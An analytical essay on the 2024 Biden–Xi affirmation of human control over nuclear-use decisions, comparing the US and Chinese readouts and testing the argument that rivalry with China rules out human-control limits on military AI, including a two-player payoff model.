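# The 2024 US–China affirmation of human control over nuclear use, and what it shows about limits on military AI

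## What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. It was their third and last in-person meeting as presidents, since Biden had two months left in office. Each government published its own account, and both accounts include a sentence about who should decide on nuclear use. According to the White House (2024), the two men affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

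That sentence, called the Lima affirmation here, is one line in a long document that deals mostly with Taiwan, trade, drugs and North Korean troops in Russia. It matters to the larger dispute over whether the United States can accept limits on military AI while it competes with China. A similar agreement may have followed. According to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes.

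Almost everything the public knows about the Lima affirmation comes from two readouts and from what American officials have said since. A readout is one government's published summary of a meeting, which the other side has not signed.

### Some terms

Every nuclear power has a system of nuclear command and control, made up of the sensors, communications, people and procedures it uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the order. In simplified form, satellites and radars first register what may be a missile launch. Officers use computers to help judge whether the launch is real and where the missiles are going. Advisers brief the leader, who decides whether to respond. A coded order then goes out to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who check that it is genuine before carrying it out. The leader's decision is one step in this process, and software can be used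 in all the others.

Much of that work is decision support, meaning software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for a person who then decides. One example would be a program that estimates the odds of an attack from radar returns. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI, note that diplomats spent most of the past decade on autonomous weapons and did not turn to decision support until 2023.

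A process has a "human in the loop" if it cannot go ahead until a person acts. A looser arrangement lets the machine proceed while a person watches and can stop it. A rule requiring either arrangement is a human-control limit, meaning that a person must make a given military decision or be able to stop it. Having a human in the loop does not guarantee good judgement, because that person may have only a few minutes and a single screen to go by.

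### The path from Woodside

The United States had made its own commitment before it asked China for one. In July 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The promise appears in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), their working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only these three countries, China and Russia as nuclear-weapon states. The Pentagon's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, contains a similar pledge to keep a "human in the loop".

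The next step was to get the other two to join. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, raised the idea in a June 2023 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association* (2023). He listed a human-in-the-loop commitment and a shared system for notifying one another of missile launches among the measures that the five might take together. He was not very hopeful about China, which he said had so far chosen not to hold substantive talks on arms control.

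By that autumn, expectations went well beyond this. Xi was due to meet Biden in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. A few days earlier, in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, Patrick, Magnier and Wang of the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources who expected the two leaders to pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, such as drones, and out of the control of nuclear warheads. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told Breaking Defense in *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the White House wanted to engage China on the nuclear issue.

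Neither half materialised at Woodside, where the two sides agreed only to talk. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), both men saw a need for their governments to discuss AI safety and "the risks of advanced AI systems". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists only "China-U.S. government talks on AI", with no mention of risk or safety. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable" and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

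The Americans then made their request in public. At a briefing for Asia-Pacific journalists on 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, was asked about keeping a human as the final decision maker in the "AI kill chain", the sequence that runs from finding a target to striking it. Dean answered about nuclear weapons, saying that only a human being would ever make an American decision on nuclear use, that Britain and France had joined in saying so, and that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, 2024). The Chinese defence ministry gave no immediate reply to Torode (2024), who covered the briefing for Reuters in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI*. In February China had already proposed that the largest nuclear powers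 negotiate a treaty among themselves against using nuclear weapons first.

The talks that Woodside had promised took place in Geneva twelve days after Dean's briefing. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation included the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry, and the statement does not mention nuclear weapons. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that the Americans complained of Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained of American "restrictions and pressure". Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI at the Center for a New American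 Security, told Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, that human control over nuclear weapons seemed "a low bar to clear", but that the Chinese military had made no such pledge.

It still had not done so by the summer. On 25 July Alexandra Bell, another State Department arms control official, told a meeting in Geneva that Washington had encouraged China and Russia to draw the same "clear red line". But she conceded in *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (Bell, 2024) that the five nuclear-weapon states had reached no consensus on the proposals from Sullivan's speech. In September a summit on military AI in Seoul produced a non-binding "blueprint for action" with a passage on human control of nuclear weapons. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted it. GZERO Media reported in *China's nuclear noncommitment*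 that China was not among them.

The sentence that appeared in Lima two months later was therefore something of a surprise. When a reporter there brought up the Seoul refusal and asked what had changed in Beijing, Sullivan declined to guess. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he said, according to the White House transcript. Since leaving office, he has written in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the negotiation took more than a year. He writes that it was difficult because the Chinese distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing would visibly set Beijing apart from Moscow. A month later he told Amanpour and Company, in *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), that it took "nearly a year".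 Lima came a year and a day after Woodside, so by either account the negotiation must have begun around the time of that summit.

This is one negotiator's version, and he has an interest in the sentence looking hard-won, but the publicly known sequence of events fits it. The Americans asked in June 2023, in May 2024 and again in July, and got nothing they could announce until November. The breakthrough probably didn't happen at the Geneva meeting. Sullivan himself writes that the meeting produced no significant results, and nobody from either defence ministry appears to have attended.

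### The two readouts compared

Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) reprints the White House text next to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English one. The Chinese-language version is the report that Han and Yang filed from Lima for the state news agency Xinhua. On AI, the three texts line up like this:

| Point | American readout | Chinese readout in English | Chinese readout in Chinese |
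|---|---|---|---|
| Progress since Woodside | "artificial intelligence-related risks" | AI | AI |
| Talks so far | "candid and constructive", on AI | the same | the same, on AI governance |
| UN resolutions on AI | each co-sponsored the other's | the same | the same |
| Need to address the risks of AI systems | present | absent | absent |
| Need to improve AI safety | present | absent | absent |
| International cooperation, and AI for the good of all | present | present | present |
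| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need" | "stressed the need" | "should maintain" |
| Military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" | present | absent | absent |

Beijing's omissions are more revealing than the difference between "affirmed" and "stressed," which is too small to support a conclusion. Beijing left risk and safety out of its summaries at both Woodside and Lima, though its Lima paragraph otherwise follows the American one closely. It did endorse cooperation and AI that benefits everyone. The nuclear sentence is the only place in the Chinese text where Beijing accepts a limit, so it is hard to dismiss as boilerplate included by oversight.

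In the Chinese text, the nuclear clause comes at the end of a long sentence about AI governance, after the UN resolutions and the call for cooperation. It reads, literally, that the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. This context shows that both governments had AI in mind, although neither government's nuclear clause contains the words "artificial intelligence" and either could in principle cover rogue officers or any other loss of human authority. An English-language item from Xinhua, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), refers explicitly to human control "instead of AI".

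It is less clear whether both sides endorsed the clause on prudent and responsible military AI. The clause goes well beyond nuclear weapons, so if both had endorsed it in Lima, the meeting would have produced a joint position, however vague, on military AI in general. At the time, only the Americans reported it. But in October 2026, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (Chen, 2026), a feature from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV on a possible turning point between the two countries on AI, said that the presidents had confirmed in Lima both human control over nuclear decisions and a prudent and responsible attitude to the military uses of AI.

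This has at least two possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to the broader clause at the meeting, and his officials may have preferred to leave it out of their summary. Or the programme's writers may have taken it from the American account while compiling a quick history of US–China talks on AI. The Chinese wording is close to a translation of the American clause, which fits both explanations. A television feature is a weaker source than a readout, but it suggests that Beijing does not now object to the public hearing such a clause. The safe conclusion is that in November 2024 both governments put the nuclear sentence on record, while the military AI clause was an American report of what the two men had said.

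### What kind of text it is

The Lima affirmation consists of two parallel, unsigned summaries, each written and controlled solely by one government. Neither defines "control", "decision" or "use". They give neither side a way to check what the other does, and they set up no committee or follow-up meeting. *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (VOV World, 2024) noted that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

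The verb "affirm" is also weak, since a government can affirm a need without promising to act on it. American officials have tended to describe the result in stronger terms. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the readout would present it as an agreement, and in his later *Amanpour* interview he described it as an undertaking that both countries "would ensure", as a matter of policy, that no AI ever received the decision to use nuclear weapons. The negotiators may well have understood it that way, but neither text contains that commitment. His January 2026 essay also calls the result a "joint statement", although the two governments issued no joint document.

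When a reporter asked how close anyone was to handing nuclear weapons to a machine, Sullivan said, "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that." He described a long-term danger in which two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and he thought a basic principle was a good place. Any further steps would be up to Beijing. He answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement.

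Sullivan said in Lima that this was the first time the United States and China had made the statement, and Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) reported the same for Reuters in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2024) described it as the first time that China had made such a statement. USIP's description is more useful because the United States had been on record since 2022, so only China's commitment was new. According to *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, from GZERO Media, that commitment followed months in which China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind.

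### Narrower than the pledges of 2022

In Lima, China affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is much less than the United States had already promised. The American, British and French paper of 2022 extends human control to "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* uses nearly the same wording for the American president's decisions, and applies it to both starting and ending nuclear use.

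The Lima sentence rules out less than the 2022 formula. Suppose a president orders a strike in response to a program's warning of incoming missiles, and nobody has reviewed that warning. This is compatible with the Lima sentence because a human made the decision. It is not compatible with the 2022 formula, which also covers actions critical to informing the decision, and determining whether an attack is under way is clearly one of those. The 2022 formula covers execution as well, so unlike the Lima sentence, it would rule out letting software alone pass on the order and release the weapons. However, it doesn't list the actions that count as critical, so each government can draw up that list for itself.

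Neither readout defines what counts as a human decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader could order in advance that a machine should launch under certain conditions, for instance if an attack had destroyed the capital, and then maintain that a human had decided. The two governments have no agreed answer on whether that would count.

The American request narrowed over time, at least in officials' public statements. In June 2023 Sullivan wanted a human in the loop for the "command, control, and employment" of nuclear weapons, which covers most of the chain. In May 2024 Dean mentioned only the decision to use them, although he was speaking off the cuff and presented his remark as a summary of the 2022 commitment. Bell returned to the full wording in July. The Seoul blueprint that September followed the language of the 2022 paper and asked for human control and involvement in "all actions",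 but China did not join it. In November China accepted the shorter version, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The narrowing probably helped to get China's agreement, though that inference rests on two data points. The Seoul text was a multilateral document that covered much else, and China may have objected to another part of it or to the other countries involved. It is also unclear whether the Americans pressed for the longer wording in private and failed, or settled early for what they could get. Either way, the two countries left Lima with different obligations. The United States still had its own wider pledge, which covers the warning before a nuclear decision and the execution after it, while the Lima sentence did not commit China to anything on either.

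## The case that competition with China rules out human-control limits

The competition argument, or race logic, is that the United States cannot accept human-control limits on military AI because China will not accept them and would gain from American restraint. The premises are that removing the human from a military decision gives an advantage, that China will take that advantage, and that nobody can check a promise not to take it. The conclusion is that a country that keeps such a promise loses to one that doesn't.

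Officials under both Biden and Trump have made versions of this case. Frank Kendall, who ran the Air Force under Biden, has made it most carefully. Among serving officials, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer under Trump, makes it most often. Kendall is a human rights lawyer and does not want to loosen the laws of war. He thinks nobody could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, and that forces that wait for a human decision will lose.

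### What removing the human would gain

Taking the human out of the loop mainly saves time. A weapon with a human in the loop has to send an operator what its sensors have found and wait for a decision. That takes seconds at best, and it needs a working data link, which an enemy can try to jam. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," Kendall told a defence forum in December 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He accepted that people could watch over what the AI was doing, but said they would lose if they tried to intervene. If he is right, even a rule requiring only that a person be able to stop the machine wouldn't solve the problem, because using that power would mean defeat.

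Michael prefers to argue from examples, several of which come from his contract dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, an Associated Press report from March 2026, he imagines having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what to shoot at. In another example, a laser shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026) transcribes an interview from that August in which he still used both examples, but gave the time to respond to the missile as two minutes.

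These examples are persuasive partly because they are easy ones. In both, the machine shoots at an object heading for Americans, and Michael himself called the missile case low risk because the interception happens in space. American forces have long worked this way. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have fully automated modes for threats too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and Pentagon policy has never required a human in the loop for lethal force (Breaking Defense, 2024). The examples show that some human-control limits would be foolish, but they are much weaker evidence about limits on machines that pick out people to attack on a crowded battlefield.

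Michael's better argument is that future military needs are hard to predict. By his account, Anthropic offered him an exception for the missile and then another for the drone swarm, and he turned down the whole approach because "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might need AI for. (Anthropic disputes parts of his account.) A limit, including one agreed with China, might rule out nothing a government needs when it accepts it but become a serious handicap as the technology changes, and the people who negotiate it can't know in advance.

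Kendall sees a second military gain in that commanders can accept losing machines. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, a book excerpt published in June, Kendall (2026) notes that infantry often have to walk towards an enemy to make him open fire and reveal his position, and he would much rather send something cheap and unmanned. This is a good argument for robots, but a remotely operated robot could draw fire just as well, so the argument counts against human control only where the link or the operator is too slow. He also questions whether a human decision is always better. At a meeting in August 2026, he said to "let the AI do it" once AI is better than a person at "deciding who to kill", though he added that one has to be confident that it is better (Air Force Times, *Let the AI do it*).

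### Why a promise from China would not help

The second step, that China will take the advantage, rests more on expectation than on evidence. Kendall made this argument to Breaking Defense (2016), saying that American forces were careful about killing civilians, that he did not expect every adversary to be, and that a force less worried about this decides faster. Michael named China specifically during the Anthropic dispute. He said in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that the military had to be ready for "what China is doing", and so it would never promise a company in writing "that we're not going to be able to defend ourselves".

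The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on the subject, was more cautious in 2021. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, it found "little evidence" that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures for making autonomous weapons safe and lawful. That is a reason to worry about Chinese weapons, but it is not evidence that Beijing has decided to do without human control or would refuse a limit that the United States also accepted.

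Fear could bring about the result anyway. Kendall says he has heard representatives of several liberal democracies say publicly that they will pursue the technology because they fear less principled countries will. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States, and they have plenty of evidence to cite. In the October 2026 feature for Chinese state television, Chen quotes Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, on winning the race for military AI, then warns about the dangers of rushing into it.

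The third step is much stronger. Militaries already want software to detect targets, guess the enemy's intentions and plan the best attack, and Kendall sees no obvious point in that range where a ban should start. There is a sharp boundary between preparing to fire and firing, but in a modern weapon it amounts to a switch, which is probably digital and may be operated by a human far away. To cheat, a country would only have to let the weapon close the switch on its own, which Kendall calls "simplicity itself". To detect this, inspectors would need detailed designs and very intrusive access, which no government would give them, and he doubts that inspections would work even with that access.

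*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the software that assigns targets and decides when to strike need not be inside the drone or missile, so an inspector who took the drone apart might not find it. NSCAI similarly called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable", although it wanted the government to fund research into possible solutions.

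These steps lead to the conclusion that the side that restrains itself loses. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because they thought promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones" (Arms Control Association, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). On this view, a treaty would take these weapons away only from the United States and its allies.

### The Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026

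The most authoritative recent document on this side of the dispute is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum that Secretary of War Hegseth sent to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) sets out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins", and he tells officials to treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". An AI system is imperfectly aligned if it doesn't reliably do what its makers and users intend, so he is accepting some accidents in exchange for speed.

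Several of his orders put this into practice:

- The military should be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
- Officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. This is the demand that Anthropic resisted.
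- One of seven lead projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The second of these matters most for human control. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are a departmental directive, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive them. Hegseth doesn't say that it should. The memorandum's public text refers to "adversaries" but does not mention China, nuclear weapons or human control, though it also has a classified annex. It is good evidence of how much the Pentagon values speed. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a later strategy, covering warships and Marine units, that repeats the trade-off between speed and alignment. But Hegseth does not discuss agreements with rivals, so he does not argue that China would reject a human-control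 limit or cheat on one.

Trump put the general idea more bluntly in July 2026, when he said of AI, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win" (Asia Times, 2026). He was talking about the technology as a whole, so the remark is weak evidence of his position on autonomous weapons. But it helps explain why officials find it hard to treat any one limit as minor, since even a small delay looks dangerous if everything depends on winning the race.

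American diplomats give a different reason for resisting limits. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in September 2026, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that the American position at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had hardened over six months. Washington's stated reason was that existing humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war. Kendall makes the same argument, and would rather prosecute people who misuse such weapons than ban the weapons. Washington would therefore have a reason to oppose a treaty even if the competition argument were wrong. The talks ended in November with a plan to continue until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

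### A strong version and a weak version

The second step can mean that China will accept no human-control limit on military AI (the strong version), or only that it will accept none that would require it to give up an advantage (the weak version). People who make the argument rarely say which they mean, and what Lima shows depends heavily on the answer.

The strong version of this argument is hard to reconcile with Lima, where China accepted a human-control limit, at least in words. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leaders have since agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations, though neither government has explained how that would work. If the report is right, the strong version is even harder to defend. Its defenders would have to argue that China gives up little by making such statements and will not keep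 to them.

The Lima affirmation is consistent with the weak version. Its defenders can say that nuclear use was always an exception, because no leader wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him. On this view, Xi gave up nothing he wanted. They can add that we can't infer anything from this about drones or missile defence, where automation would help a country win. Neither Kendall nor Michael mentions Lima in the remarks above, but this is the natural reading for anyone who shares their view.

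The exception for nuclear weapons also predates the Lima affirmation. The NSCAI commissioners rejected a ban on autonomous weapons, but in the same chapter they urged Washington to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They described human authorisation as existing American policy. They also wanted AI to help with early warning of an attack, so their exception was as narrow as the one in the Lima affirmation. They saw one reason a government might want to automate a launch, which is that its leaders might trust machines more than people to carry out their orders.

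The weak version is also closer to what officials seem to believe. Michael says that the Pentagon is working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told The Information in October, "You can't give models the control over humans." He also told CBS that law and Pentagon policy already bar AI from making final targeting decisions without human involvement. That claim is hard to reconcile with the automated modes of Patriot and Aegis, but someone who objected to human control as such wouldn't make it.

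The weak version can become impossible to test. If its defenders treat Beijing's acceptance of a limit as proof that China gave up nothing, then no agreement could ever count against the argument. They need to say in advance which limits would require China to give up something. A simple model helps by separating the advantage of automating from the drawbacks.

### The argument as a two-player game

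Suppose that the United States and China must each choose whether to automate a military decision or keep a human in control of it. Let *a* be the advantage a country gains if it alone automates, and assume that its rival loses the same amount. Let *c* be the harm to each country from the accidents that one automated side causes. Both countries are harmed because an accidental war would involve them both. If both automate, the advantages cancel out and each country suffers 2*c* in harm from accidents.

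| | China restrains | China automates |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | US: 0; China: 0 | US: −*a* − *c*; China: *a* − *c* |
| US automates | US: *a* − *c*; China: −*a* − *c* | US: −2*c*; China: −2*c* |

If China restrains, automating changes the United States' payoff from 0 to *a* − *c*. If China automates, automating changes the United States' payoff from −*a* − *c* to −2*c*. The change is *a* − *c* in both cases, so automating is the better choice for the United States exactly when *a* exceeds *c*. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true for China.

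Here are two cases. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either quantity.

| | Nuclear launch (*a* = 1, *c* = 10) | Conventional engagement (*a* = 5, *c* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 each | 0 each |
| One automates | −9 for it, −11 for the other | 3 for it, −7 for the other |
| Both automate | −20 each | −4 each |

In the nuclear case, a country does best to restrain itself even if its rival automates, because restraint gives it −11 and automating gives it −20. In the conventional case, each country does better by automating whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if the other restrains, and −4 instead of −7 if the other automates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country's best choice leaves both with −4, when both would get 0 if they restrained themselves.

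I think this is the competition argument at its strongest, so it is worth stating what follows for promises.

In this model, a promise alone never changes what either country does. If *c* exceeds *a*, both would restrain themselves without it, and if *a* exceeds *c*, both would break it. On this reading, the Lima affirmation is an example of the first case, and both countries would have kept human control over nuclear use without it.

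NSCAI also applied the term "prisoner's dilemma" to nuclear launch, but the commissioners described a different game. They thought countries would have less incentive to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others were not building them. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence would make no difference, because automating is the better choice whether or not the other side does it. The commissioners' description fits a situation in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other side shows it too. In that situation, even a promise that nobody can check might help by reassuring both sides.

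### What the model leaves out

The table describes a single choice, but the United States and China will face it repeatedly. Suppose they play the conventional case every year, each restrains itself until the other cheats, and both then automate for good. The side that cheats gains 3 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year. If it gives each year half the weight of the year before, those later losses add up to 4, so cheating leaves it worse off. But this assumes that the other side notices within the year. If that takes two years, the cheating side gains 4.5 and later loses only 2. Repeated play can therefore sustain restraint only if each side can find out fairly quickly what the other is doing, which is why Kendall's point about the hidden switch matters so much.

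In the model, both governments also know *c*. In reality they don't, and there are reasons to think it could be high. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, warns that targeting software can fail without warning in conditions unlike those it was trained on, and that enemies will learn to deceive it. This uncertainty can reverse the result. If *a* is 5 and *c* is equally likely to be 2 or 10, the expected value of *c* is 6, and restraint becomes the better choice for a government that goes by averages. A government that trusts its engineers too much will underestimate *c* and wrongly reject restraint. Hegseth's sentence about speed and alignment amounts to a claim that *a* is greater than *c* for military AI in general, but he estimates neither.

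A recent near miss gives some idea of what *c* might include. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, relays a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 because an AI chatbot had misidentified what was on board. One source said that it "almost started a war". Chen quotes the CNN reporter as saying that officers rechecked the intelligence just before the operation and found that AI had helped to write it. An error by one side's software could have hurt both countries, and people caught it because they still had time to check. The chatbot was decision support and people were in charge throughout, so the case doesn't show what an autonomous weapon would have done.

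Accidents may also be more likely when two automated forces face each other, since each can react to the other's mistakes before anyone steps in. Suppose this lowers each country's payoff by a further 4 in the conventional case. If both automate, each now gets −8, which is worse than the −7 it would get by restraining alone. Automating is still the better choice against a rival that restrains itself, but not against one that automates. Each country then wants to be the only one to automate, and has a reason to move first in the hope that the other will hold back. The two would still be racing, but expecting China to automate anyway would give the United States a reason not to.

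## The case that the Lima affirmation weakens that argument

The people who draw a wider lesson from Lima are mostly negotiators and the analysts who advise them. Sullivan makes the boldest claim, writing in a 2026 essay that the nuclear sentence "demonstrated that the two AI superpowers can engage in constructive risk management" while still competing hard. Camp and Bachman are more careful in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), written for Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They conclude that China's positions on military AI "may have red lines". Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler go further in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) and urge the two governments to extend the talks to conventional weapons.

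None of them is answering Kendall or Michael directly, but their evidence bears on each step of the competition argument.

### One limit that China accepted

In November 2024, China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That single counterexample refutes the universal claim that China will accept no human-control limit on military AI. The claim had seemed plausible because China had stayed out of an American declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed, and then out of the Seoul blueprint. Camp and Bachman suggest that Beijing may have been reluctant to narrow its military options.

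There may be a second, weaker counterexample. According to Camp and Bachman, Chinese delegates at the Seoul summit said that major powers should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. Nearly the same wording appears in the Lima clause on military AI, which is only in the American readout. Beijing had used the phrase itself, so Xi probably had no objection to it. But the clause adds little because it doesn't rule out any particular weapon or practice.

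The obvious reply is that this does not refute the weak version of the competition argument, since China may still refuse any limit that would deprive it of an advantage. Five days after Lima, the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024) called the affirmation a great achievement but warned that a nuclear agreement was "far easier to achieve" than one on other autonomous weapons.

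Others doubt that China's acceptance means much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that opposes arms control for AI, expects the Communist Party to make sure nobody in China obeys such rules, and compares this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles. Stokes and Remler, who favour talks, concede that Beijing has a poor record of keeping agreements, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. The Lima affirmation can't settle this, because outsiders can't see whether China is keeping its word.

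So the counterexample defeats only the cruder form of the argument. That still matters in practice, because only that form gives Washington a reason not to ask China for limits. If China will accept some limits and refuse others, someone has to find out which. Camp and Bachman think bargaining over one issue at a time is more likely to work than seeking a sweeping agreement.

### A refusal that did not last

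People who make the competition argument also tend to treat Chinese refusal as permanent. In late 2023 that seemed reasonable. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* judged that the Biden administration had been too ambitious in hoping for even a non-binding statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Oriana Skylar Mastro of Stanford, quoted in Asia Times, thought a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command should be one of the first agreements between the two countries, but she doubted that Biden and Xi would agree to arms control talks on the subject.

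Within a year Xi had accepted a narrower promise, even while his government was resisting nuclear arms talks in general. A few senior people seem to have handled the discussions. After Woodside, Biden's aides told the New York Times that Sullivan would keep discussing the matter with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official. Sullivan also raised AI risk with Xi in Beijing in late August 2024. Less than two weeks later China stayed out of the Seoul blueprint, but two months after that it accepted the Lima sentence, so its behaviour at Seoul was a poor guide to what it would accept at Lima.

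Sceptics can answer that Beijing agreed to the affirmation because it was giving up nothing. If China had no plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons, it could change its public position without changing its policy.

An earlier episode supports the sceptics. In 1997 American officials tried to get China to agree that neither country would aim its nuclear missiles at the other. The attempt failed because Beijing wanted a mutual promise never to use nuclear weapons first, according to a news story hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1998). About eight months later the two countries' leaders announced the pledge anyway (The White House, *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit*, 1998), and President Clinton said he had conceded nothing on first use. Critics objected that nobody could verify the pledge and that either side could retarget its missiles in minutes (Arms Control Association,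 *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*).

Beijing had therefore dropped a firm condition in less than a year, in exchange for a promise that required it to give up almost nothing. Wider limits did not follow. Two decades later, *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) described China as still reluctant to join the agreements limiting American and Russian long-range forces. The pattern held in May 2026. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) said that China had ruled out discussing its nuclear build-up with Trump, but that the two leaders could still make progress on the nuclear risks of AI.

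This is a strong reply, but if China gave up nothing by agreeing to the Lima sentence, it doesn't explain why Beijing took more than a year to accept it. "With the Chinese government, there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit," Sullivan writes. He describes two obstacles, distrust of Washington and ties to Moscow, and neither is a military interest in automated launch. If he is right, China sometimes refuses limits it could live with, and Washington can't tell from a refusal alone whether the limit is one of those.

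### Minutes to decide

Kendall's case for removing the human rests on how little time there is to decide, and a national leader has the least time after a warning of nuclear attack. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between China and the United States, and the president has only part of that to decide. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, describes a possible future in which leaders with "little time to act" choose from a list of strikes that an algorithm has drawn up. Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

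Governments have chosen to keep humans in nuclear launch decisions, which would be an obvious place to remove them if a short deadline were reason enough. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, cites the Lima affirmation as evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia said that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, and the United States said that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions.

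Hegseth and Michael's administration made that American promise, even though they had argued for speed and against fixed limits. It has no stated exceptions and no expiry date. American officials evidently do weigh speed against the harm from a mistake, as in the payoff table, and in this case they decided speed mattered less.

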